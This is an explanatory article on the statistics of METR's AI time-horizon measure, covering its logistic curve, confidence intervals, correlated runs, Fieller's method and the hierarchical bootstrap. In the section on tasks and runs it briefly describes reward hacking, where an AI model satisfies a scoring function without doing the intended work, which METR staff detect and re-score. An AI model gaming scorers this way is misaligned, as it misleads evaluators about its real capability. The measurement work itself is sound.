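# Statistical uncertainty in the time horizons of AI agents

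## What a time horizon is and what data it rests on

The 50% time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. It is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). They did the work at METR, a research nonprofit that has since published horizons for dozens of AI models. These horizons have grown exponentially with model release date. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), call METR's work a key source of guidance on how fast AI is advancing.

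METR gives each horizon a 95% confidence interval, and the intervals are wide. In March 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but did not take the 12 hours literally. Cotra pointed out that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that METR has more often had to guess how long the very long tasks take a person.

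### Tasks, human times and runs

Each task in these tests has written instructions, a field for the answer and a function that scores the result automatically. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes 1 minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the 8-hour tasks is to write custom code for graphics processors, with the aim of making a program that tests financial trades 30 times as fast.

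Each of those durations is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR times paid professionals where it can and otherwise relies on estimates. These people come to the task without background knowledge of the project. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its time horizon estimates, therefore suggests reading a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in 2 hours. The calculation does not include the time the AI model spends, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that Opus 4.6 works alone for 12 hours. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

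An AI model takes the tests as an agent, meaning a language model joined to software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Each attempt at a task is called a run and counts as either a success or a failure. Many tasks have a clear right answer. Where the scoring function returns a grade on a scale, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For most of these tasks, the pass mark is the target score that human testers were also given. For a handful of 8-hour machine learning tasks, it is the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours. METR's staff also check for reward hacking, in which an AI model satisfies the scoring function without doing the intended work, and re-score the runs where they find it.

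The Opus 4.6 estimate uses the TH1.1 task suite, which METR released in January 2026. Its 228 tasks take humans from about a second to about 30 hours, and come from the same three collections as the tasks in its predecessor, TH1.

| Collection | Kind of task | Human time | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | Single steps in a software developer's work | About 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
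| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | Varied software tasks | 1 minute to about 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering in machine learning | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |

Nguyen and Fithian count 79 task families among the 228 tasks. A task family is a group of similar tasks on which an AI model's results tend to be correlated. One family, for example, consists of factual questions to research on Wikipedia. Some families have a single task, and the largest has 20. The suite is therefore much less varied than 228 unrelated tasks would be.

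METR has given two figures for the number of runs per task. Its horizon page gives six. Kwa and colleagues give about eight, since some runs failed for technical reasons. A research note that METR published in March 2026 also gives eight as the typical number, and *METR Time Horizons*, an outside summary by Epoch AI, gives around eight. The horizon page also gives about 1,000 runs as the total for a whole evaluation. Six runs on each of the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks would make 972, while six on all 228 tasks would make 1,368, so the figure of six may apply only to the longer tasks. With either six or eight runs per task, an AI model's success rate on any one task is coarse, because it can only be a multiple of one-sixth or one-eighth.

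### The fitted curve

For each AI model METR ends up with a list of tasks, each with a human time and the share of runs that succeeded. Success becomes rarer as human time grows. METR summarises the decline with a statistical model, an equation with two unknown quantities that it adjusts until the equation matches the results as well as it can:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this equation, p is the predicted probability that the AI model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives almost 0 for large negative numbers, almost 1 for large positive ones, and exactly one half for 0. The two unknowns, h and β, describe the AI model. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast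 predicted success falls as human time grows.

Because the equation uses logarithms, ratios of time matter and differences do not. A step from 1 minute to 2 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as a step from 4 hours to 8. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) With natural logarithms, the whole equation reduces to

odds of success = (h/t)^β

An invented AI model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has odds of 1 to 1 on a 2-hour task, so its predicted success is 50%. On a 30-minute task, h/t is 4, so the odds are 4 to 1 and predicted success is 80%. On an 8-hour task the odds are 1 to 4 and predicted success is 20%. To find a horizon, one starts from a probability p and calculates the human time at which the curve reaches it, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). This curve crosses 50% at 2 hours and 80% at 30 minutes, and METR would publish those times as the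 model's 50% and 80% horizons. If β were 2 instead, the 50% horizon would stay at 2 hours, the 80% horizon would rise to 1 hour, and predicted success on the 8-hour task would drop to about 6%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1, so the example with β = 1 is fairly realistic.

The method borrows from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the pattern of answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty beforehand, using the time humans take to complete it, so it can state ability in minutes and hours.

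A predicted success rate of 50% is an average over tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can differ greatly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the horizon using this kind of average. They treat the tasks as draws from a larger pool, and define an AI model's horizon as the human time at which its average success rate, over all tasks in the pool with that human time, is one half. The horizon therefore depends on both the AI model and the pool of tasks. METR estimates it from a sample of 228 tasks, and a different sample from the same pool would give a somewhat different estimate.

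METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It does this separately for each AI model, without using release dates, so the upward trend in horizons that METR's plot shows is not an assumption of the statistical model.

METR multiplies each task's contribution to this calculation by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that a family of 20 similar tasks doesn't count for as much as 20 unrelated tasks. A task that is alone in its family gets a weight of 1, while each task in a family of 16 gets 1/4, for a family total of 4. This is a compromise between no weighting, which would give the family of 16 a total of 16, and a weight of 1/n, which would give every family a total of 1. The calculation uses each task's success rate, so extra runs make that rate more precise but don't increase the task's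 weight.

### From TH1 to TH2

METR has changed the suite twice. TH1, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. For TH1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring functions had errors or AI models could easily game the task. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

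A correction on 3 March 2026 removed a penalty that had been included in the fitting procedure by mistake. The penalty had pulled slopes towards zero and made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. Published figures depend on both the task suite and the version of the calculation. For example, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, was 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1 and 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1 in January 2026. It was about 4.9 hours in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

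A month after TH1.1's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the leading AI models failed too few of its tasks for the results to tell them apart well. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its horizon page, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The equation can produce a horizon of any length, but no task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and far above that length the curve is extrapolation. The upper limit for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the human time for the longest task. According to Metavert, the 8 May update was still the latest in the page's log on 6 October.

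*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2 on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had AI models design new evaluations, which its own researchers scored. Work of that kind has no automatic scoring function, so whether a run succeeded is a matter of judgement.

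### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions. If METR repeatedly drew a fresh suite of tasks from the same pool, tested the same AI model on it, and computed a new horizon with a 95% interval, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the horizon the model would have on the whole pool, provided the procedure works as intended. The 95% is the procedure's success rate, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true horizon.

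METR uses a bootstrap, which treats the data already collected as the pool to draw from, because writing tasks and timing people on them is too expensive to build hundreds of new suites. Suppose a suite had only five tasks, A to E. The computer draws five times, putting each task back after drawing it, and might get A, A, C, D and D. It then fits the curve to this altered suite, in which A and D count twice and B and E are missing, and records the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons leaves the 95% interval. METR's version is a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws task families and runs as well as tasks.

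Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon on TH1 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors explained that the lower end is 1 hour 49 minutes because, in 2.5% of the redraws, harder tasks come up often enough by chance to push the horizon below that. The same author said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. They added that METR's intervals had historically reached about a factor of two in each direction, and had become wider for the newest AI models as the suite neared saturation.

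## Why few tasks and few runs give wide intervals

An evaluation with more than 200 tasks and about 1,000 runs can still have an interval that extends a factor of two each way, because most of the tasks are much shorter or much longer than the AI model's horizon and add little to the estimate. Repeated runs on one task also tend to end the same way, so six runs on one task add much less information than single runs on six different tasks.

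### How much one task adds

Suppose nobody knows whether an AI model's horizon is 2 hours or 4 hours, but its slope is 0.6 per doubling of human time. That is roughly the average on METR's original suite, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Each doubling of human time then lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.6, which divides the odds of success by about 1.8. (With the natural logarithms used earlier, the same slope is β = 0.87.)

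On a 1-minute task, predicted success is 98.4% if the horizon is 2 hours and 99.1% if it is 4 hours, a difference too small to detect with a few runs. On a 2-hour task, the predictions are 50% and 65%, so a moderate number of such tasks would begin to show which horizon is right.

The information a task gives about the horizon h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of success. If log h rises by a small amount δ, p rises by βp(1 − p)δ, so the sensitivity of p to log h is βp(1 − p). The result of a single run, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in an observation as the squared sensitivity divided by the variance, which here is β²p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain.

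For an AI model with a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the amounts are:

| Human time | Predicted success | p(1 − p) | Tasks needed to match one 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 0.076 | 3.3 |
| 1.9 minutes | 97% | 0.026 | 10 |
| 28 seconds | 99.2% | 0.008 | 31 |
| 7 seconds | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 100 |

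Tasks longer than the horizon follow the same pattern, so an 8-hour task gives as much information about the horizon as a 30-minute one. For this AI model, the 66 SWAA tasks, the shortest in the suite, together give no more direct information about the horizon than two or three tasks of about 2 hours. Consistent with this, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the SWAA tasks changed the estimated horizons by less than 10%.

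Since p is the curve's prediction for a given length, a 2-hour task that the AI model solves in every run still counts in full, because its outcome could not be predicted from its length. Tasks add little at lengths where the AI model passes nearly everything or fails nearly everything.

### The variance formula

If the slope β were known, the variance of log h would be one divided by the total information, or 1/(β²W), where W is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks. But METR estimates the slope from the same data, and an error in the slope can also shift the estimated horizon.

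To see by how much, let x be the logarithm of a task's human time, and give each task the weight w = p(1 − p). Let x̄ be the weighted mean of x, which marks the centre of the informative tasks. The fitted curve is a straight line if the vertical axis shows log odds:

log odds of success = c − β(x − x̄)

Here c is the height of the line at the centre of the informative tasks. The estimate of c has variance 1/W, and the estimate of β has variance 1/S, where S, the sum of w(x − x̄)², measures how widely the informative tasks are spread. Measuring x from x̄ makes the errors in the two estimates roughly independent.

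The horizon is where the line crosses zero, so log h = x̄ + c/β. A small error in c moves log h by that error divided by β. A small error in β moves log h by the error times (log h − x̄)/β, since a tilt of the line matters more the further the crossing point is from the centre. Squaring both effects and adding them gives

Var(log h) ≈ (1/β²) [1/W + (log h − x̄)²/S]

Toxicologists have long used this formula for the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a population. Here, human time corresponds to the dose and a failed run corresponds to a death. *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* (Lei and Sun, 2018) gives a version based on the normal curve, with slightly different weights but the same two terms.

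Suppose an AI model attempts 30 unrelated tasks once each. The tasks are spread evenly on the log scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and the model's horizon is in the middle, at 2 hours. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, p(1 − p) averages 0.2 over these tasks, so W is 6. The horizon is at the centre of the informative tasks, so the second term is zero. The variance is 1/(0.36 × 6), or 0.46, and the standard error is its square root, 0.68 doublings. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 1.33 doublings, or a factor of about 2.5. It therefore runs from 48 minutes to 5 hours.

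Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error and reduces the factor to about 1.6. Reducing it to 1.25 would require more than 500 tasks between 15 minutes and 16 hours long, over twice the total number of tasks in TH1.1.

Adding shorter tasks does not narrow the interval much. Continuing the series down to 1 second, with the same five tasks per doubling, would add about 50 tasks. The suite would then have about 80 unrelated tasks, roughly as many as TH1.1 has task families. The 50 short tasks would raise W only from 6.0 to 7.1, and the interval would still be a factor of 2.4 each way. They would mainly make the estimate of the slope more precise.

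The second term matters when the same suite is used on a stronger AI model. If the horizon is 16 hours, the length of the longest task, all the information comes from tasks no longer than the horizon. W drops to 4.2, which would by itself widen the interval to a factor of 3. But the centre of the informative tasks is now about 3 hours, more than two doublings below the horizon, so any error in the slope also shifts the horizon estimate. Together the two terms give a factor of 5.6 each way.

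Adding ten tasks with lengths spread evenly between 16 and 64 hours would reduce that factor to 2.7. The same reduction would take about 150 more tasks of the existing lengths. When an AI model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in a suite, having some tasks longer than its horizon matters much more than the number of tasks.

### Why extra runs add so little

So far each task has had one run. If METR makes six independent runs per task, W is six times as large, and the 30-task interval shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to less than 1.5. But runs of the same task are far from independent, because an AI model is better suited to some 2-hour tasks than to others. If it fails a task once, it will probably fail it again.

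Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same task, among tasks of similar human time. The average of m runs then has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m, where m independent runs would give p(1 − p)/m. So m correlated runs are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, six runs count as six. When ρ is 1, every run on a task repeats the first, and six runs count as one. The same kind of correction is used for clustered yes-or-no data elsewhere: *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) substitutes effective sample sizes for the actual ones when computing confidence intervals.

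The GPT-5 results described earlier give a rough value for ρ. Suppose that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5's true success rate is 100% on the third it always solved, 0% on the third it always failed and 50% on the mixed third. These rates have a mean of 50% and a variance of 1/6. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p), which is 1/4, gives a ρ of 2/3. Six or eight runs then count as about 1.4 independent runs. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1.5, since the formula approaches 1/ρ.

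These figures depend on the assumed success rates, but six runs count as fewer than two under both of the following alternatives. If the rates in the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, ρ would be 0.78 and six runs would count as 1.2. A task with a true success rate of 90% has a better than even chance of six successes in six runs, so GPT-5's true success rate is probably below 100% on some of the tasks it solved every time. If the true rates were 95% for the tasks it always solved and 5% for those it never solved, ρ would be 0.54 and six runs would count as 1.6.

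Nguyen and Fithian found the same kind of agreement across all 26 AI models they studied. They counted how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. If the runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. The expected share is high because many tasks are far from the horizon, where even independent runs nearly always agree. At the horizon, six independent runs would all agree only 3% of the time, while about two thirds of GPT-5's sets did.

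In the 30-task example, six runs per task count as 1.4 runs, which narrows the interval from a factor of 2.5 to 2.2. Unlimited runs would narrow it to 2.1. Using the same 180 runs on 180 different tasks would bring it below 1.5, but someone would have to write 150 more tasks and time people on them. For comparison, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an interval for GPT-5 on TH1 that reaches a factor of 2.0 in each direction.

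Related tasks give overlapping information, as runs do, so the same formula applies to them. METR gives a family of 16 tasks a total weight of 4. By the formula, the family would be equivalent to 4 independent tasks if results on any two of its tasks had a correlation of 0.2.

### What repeated runs can identify

Repeated runs show how much tasks of the same length differ from each other, which single runs cannot show. This matters for a dispute about what the horizon curve means. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. After Fergus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves to the data, Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate (the hazard) declines as a task goes on.

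Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve cannot support that conclusion, because it can look as if the hazard declines even when no task has a declining hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of one failure per hour and the other half one failure per 10 hours. Among very short tasks, the average hazard is 0.55 per hour. By 5 hours, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind, so the hazard read from the overall curve drops to 0.11 per hour, although neither kind's hazard has changed.

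Zhao made this precise with a statistical model in which each task has its own difficulty and the total hazard accumulated over a task of length t grows as t^k. The hazard within a task falls if k is below 1, is constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proved that a horizon curve with slope β, in natural logarithms, is compatible with every k of at least β. METR's slopes are mostly below 1, so falling, constant and rising hazards could all produce the same curve. Adding more tasks would not distinguish between them if each task had only one run.

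Within this statistical model, pairs of runs on the same task can determine k. For both runs to succeed, the AI model has to survive the task's hazard twice, which is as likely as completing a single run on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, for example, two successes on 1-hour tasks are as likely as one success on 2-hour tasks. If we plot the chance of one success and the chance of two successes against task length, the horizontal distance between the curves therefore gives k. If every task were always solved or never solved, requiring a second success would not lower the chance, and the two curves would coincide.

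The GPT-5 thirds show how the calculation works. One run succeeds 50% of the time. Two runs both succeed on all of the solved third and a quarter of the mixed third, or 42% of tasks. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, single-run success falls to 42% at about 1.5 times the horizon, so k would be about 1.8. Zhao's estimates of k, which use tasks of all lengths, are higher, at about 3.7 on TH1 and 2.2 on TH1.1. In Zhao's statistical model, they imply correlations between runs at the horizon of 0.79 and 0.75, somewhat above the 2/3 from the thirds. Six runs would then count as 1.2 or 1.3 independent runs.

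Sets of four runs give a similar result. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026), which found that the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, averaged over AI models. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, it would be about seven times shorter if runs on tasks of the same length were independent.

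Interpreting k as a hazard within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of an 8-hour task is as hard as a task that consists of that hour alone. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data record only whether a run succeeded at the end, so they are generally not enough to tell whether the assumption fails. If the early steps of long tasks are harder, the success rate drops faster with task length, just as it would with a rising hazard.

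Zhao therefore tested the assumption on a task where a computer can check every step. The AI model received lists of numbers and had to do a chain of small multiplications and additions. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the open language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Three further experiments, one of them with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also found lower accuracy on the shared steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial and did not involve agents, so the size of the effect may differ on METR's suite, but the experiments show that the assumption can fail.

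Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five leading AI models on TH1 and nine of ten on TH1.1, which suggests a rising hazard. The TH1.1 result is fragile, because it held for none of the ten models when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Even where the result holds, k may be above 1 because longer tasks are harder from the start. The firmer conclusion is that horizon curves do not show AI models becoming less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

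### Why the intervals are lopsided

The variance formula gives an interval that extends by the same factor in both directions, but METR's intervals for the strongest AI models extend much further upwards than downwards. For Opus 4.6, the lower bound is the estimate divided by 2.3, and the upper bound is the estimate multiplied by 5.5.

The reason is that a high horizon can hide behind a flat slope. Compare an AI model that has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling with one that has a horizon of 64 hours and a slope of 0.3:

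| Human time | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 82% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 50% |

For tasks of up to 16 hours, the predictions never differ by more than 15 percentage points. Tasks of 64 hours would best tell the two apart, but a suite that stops at 16 hours has none. A horizon that is much too low is easier to rule out, because it predicts failures at lengths where the suite has many tasks and the AI model mostly succeeds.

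Statisticians met this problem in dose-response studies. The log of the median lethal dose is a ratio of two estimates, with the slope in the denominator. If the slope might be close to zero, the ratio might be enormous. In the first half of the 20th century, Edgar Fieller developed a method for finding confidence limits for ratios, and David Finney proposed applying it to the median dose. Sitter and Wu (1993), in *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, found Fieller's intervals generally superior to symmetric ones.

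For horizons, the method tests each candidate value in turn. If a candidate is the true log horizon, the true line crosses zero there, so the fitted line should be close to zero too. Let d be the candidate's distance from x̄. The fitted log odds at that point are c − βd, and their variance is 1/W + d²/S. Fieller's interval contains every candidate for which

(c − βd)² ≤ 1.96² (1/W + d²/S)

For a candidate far beyond the longest task, d is large and the d² terms dominate, so the left side grows as β²d² and the right side as 1.96²d²/S. The interval's behavior depends on the ratio of the right side to the left, g = 1.96²/(β²S). When g is close to 0, the method gives nearly the same interval as the variance formula. As g rises towards 1, the upper limit tends to infinity. When g is above 1, the slope is not significantly different from zero, and the data cannot exclude arbitrarily distant candidates.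 Lei and Sun describe the limits in that case as having no practical importance. SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure* describes software that reports them as missing when the inequality yields no ordinary interval.

The figures below show how the width of the interval changes as AI models improve, using the suite of about 80 unrelated tasks that range from 1 second to 16 hours. They assume a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and six runs per task, which count as 1.4 independent runs.

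| Horizon | Variance formula, each way | Fieller, downwards | Fieller, upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 8 hours | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | 7.5 times |
| 16 hours | 4.3 times | 2.8 times | about 60 times |

As the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the lower limit loses little precision, but the upper limit soon stops being useful. At a horizon of 16 hours, the interval runs from about 6 hours to nearly 1,000. METR obtains its intervals by resampling instead of by Fieller's method, but they are lopsided for the same reason. Some of the resampled suites happen to contain few long tasks that the AI model failed, so the curve fitted to them is flat and crosses 50% only at a very long task length.

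The strongest AI models also have flatter fitted slopes than average, which widens their intervals further. Zhao's estimates on TH1.1 correspond to slopes of 0.55 per doubling for GPT-5 and 0.42 for Opus 4.6. With a slope of 0.42, the interval for the 8-hour horizon in the table would extend a factor of 3 below the estimate and a factor of 12 above it. METR attributes some of the flatness to occasional failures on very easy tasks. Such failures have almost zero probability under the logistic curve unless its slope is shallow, so a few of them can flatten the whole fit. TH1.1 also lacks the very long tasks that could constrain the other end of the curve.

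METR saw the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. As AI models came close to answering every question correctly, their success depended less on how long the questions took people, and METR concluded that it could not robustly measure the models' horizons.

Adding more long tasks helps narrow the interval. METR reported that when TH1.1 roughly doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The lower side narrowed less, with the estimate going from 2.6 times the lower limit to 1.9 times.

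## How METR computes its intervals by resampling families, tasks and runs

The usual formulas for the error in a fitted curve assume that all runs are independent, as does METR's fitting procedure. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the fitted curves may still be right. Intervals based on it would be far too narrow, because correlated runs and tasks carry less information than independent ones. METR therefore uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples whole families before resampling the tasks and runs within them.

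### The procedure

METR's research note of March 2026 gives the order of the redraws. For one AI model on TH1.1, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw 79 task families from the 79 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. For each family drawn, draw tasks from it in the same way, as many as the family contains.
3. For each task drawn, draw from its runs, again putting each one back.
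4. Recompute the weights that keep large families from dominating the fit.
5. Fit the logistic curve to the redrawn data and record the horizon.
6. Repeat thousands of times, sort the recorded horizons, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the interval.

Suppose a small suite has two tasks in family A, one in family B and three in family C. Redrawing the families might give C, A and C, so the redrawn suite, or resample, would have eight tasks instead of six. Redrawing the tasks within each family might then give one copy of C its second task twice and its third task once, and the other copy a different mix. If the AI model passed C's third task in three of six runs, six draws from those runs might include four passes, and the task would enter the fit with a success rate of 67% instead of 50%.

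When a family is drawn more than once, its tasks' weights depend on how the copies are counted. If the two copies of C count as one family of six tasks, each task's weight falls from 1/√3 to 1/√6, and C's total weight rises by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. An early version of METR's code did not make this adjustment. Kwa and colleagues used the fix as one of several real programming jobs on which they compared people with AI models. A METR employee finished it in 20 minutes. An outside contractor took 113 minutes to produce a version that still needed changes, and all three AI models tested failed on every run.

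Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for their published error bars. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the bootstrap. That is roughly the number needed for 10,000 resamples for each of 30 AI models. With 10,000 resamples, 250 of the recorded horizons lie above the upper limit, enough to locate it fairly precisely. METR has published three versions of the TH1 interval for Opus 4.5, all around the same estimate of 289 minutes. The upper limit is 1,225 minutes in that note, and 1,268 and 1,285 minutes in METR's announcement of TH1.1. Random variation in the resampling therefore moves the limit by a few percent at most, which is trivial compared with the width of the interval.

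### What each level of redrawing adds

A simpler bootstrap could redraw only the runs, or only the tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared these two options for their forecast of when AI models will reach a one-month horizon, but not for the horizon of any single model.

Imagine a suite of 24 families with two tasks each, in which all 48 tasks take a person 2 hours. An AI model attempts every task six times. Its results follow six patterns, with four families showing each pattern:

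| Families | Runs passed on one task | Runs passed on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The AI model passes 144 of its 288 runs, so its horizon is 2 hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the slope at 0.6 per doubling of human time, so that the horizon depends only on the overall success rate. The width of the 95% interval then depends heavily on what the bootstrap redraws:

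| Redrawn | 95% interval for the success rate | 95% interval for the horizon, each way |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 47% to 53% | 1.15 times |
| Tasks only | 38% to 62% | 1.8 times |
| Families only | 34% to 66% | 2.2 times |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 33% to 67% | 2.3 times |

Redrawing only the runs keeps all 48 tasks in every resample. A task that the AI model passed six times out of six stays at six out of six, and only the 16 tasks with mixed results can vary. The resulting interval shows how far the horizon might move if METR tested the same model again on the same tasks. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. METR's published intervals include that uncertainty, so METR warned that they overstate the variation between runs when it compared two testing programs on identical tasks.

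Resampling only the tasks captures much of the chance variation in which tasks ended up in the suite. But it treats the 48 tasks as independent, and in the invented data the two tasks in a family usually have similar results. It also captures most of the chance variation between runs, because the success rates that the bootstrap resamples already include it.

Redrawing only the families gives nearly the full width, because each family's average already reflects which two tasks METR happened to write for it and how the runs happened to go. Redrawing the tasks and runs as well counts some of that chance variation twice. In this example, the double counting raises the standard error by about 5%, so METR's three-level procedure gives a slightly wider interval than necessary.

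In a March 2026 note, METR likewise ranks the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its time horizons, above the choice of statistical model.

### Missing families and the upper limit

These are some of METR's published intervals for TH1.1. The Opus 4.6 figure, which Cotra reported, is from March 2026. The others are from January, before METR removed the mistaken penalty from its calculation.

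| AI model | Horizon | 95% interval | Estimate divided by lower limit | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
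| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The intervals are narrowest for AI models with horizons of about 2 hours.

In the bootstrap, the distant upper limits of the strongest AI models come from resamples in which whole families are missing. Each of the 79 draws has a 78 in 79 chance of picking something other than a given family, so the family is absent from (78/79)^79, or 37%, of resamples. The chance that k particular families are all absent is (1 − k/79)^79:

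| Number of families | Resamples that contain none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

Suppose an AI model fails long tasks in only three families and passes all the other long tasks. In 4.7% of resamples, it has no failures on long tasks. Without those failures to lower it, the fitted curve crosses 50% at an extremely long human time or never. The interval's upper limit is the horizon that 2.5% of resamples exceed. Since 4.7% is more than 2.5%, the limit falls among these resamples, and its value is determined by the equation's shape and a few stray failures on short tasks.

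With four such families, only 1.6% of resamples lack them all, and the upper limit falls among resamples that still include some long failures. A percentile depends only on how many resamples lie beyond it, so the upper limit is the same whether the horizons in that 1.6% are 200 hours or 200 years. One additional family can therefore reduce an absurd upper limit to a finite and fairly modest one.

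The upper limit may still be very high, because it comes from another 7% of resamples, in which only one of the four families is drawn, and only once. The average resample includes four draws from these families. If the long failures came from ten families instead, a resample near the upper limit would still include about five draws from them, half the usual number.

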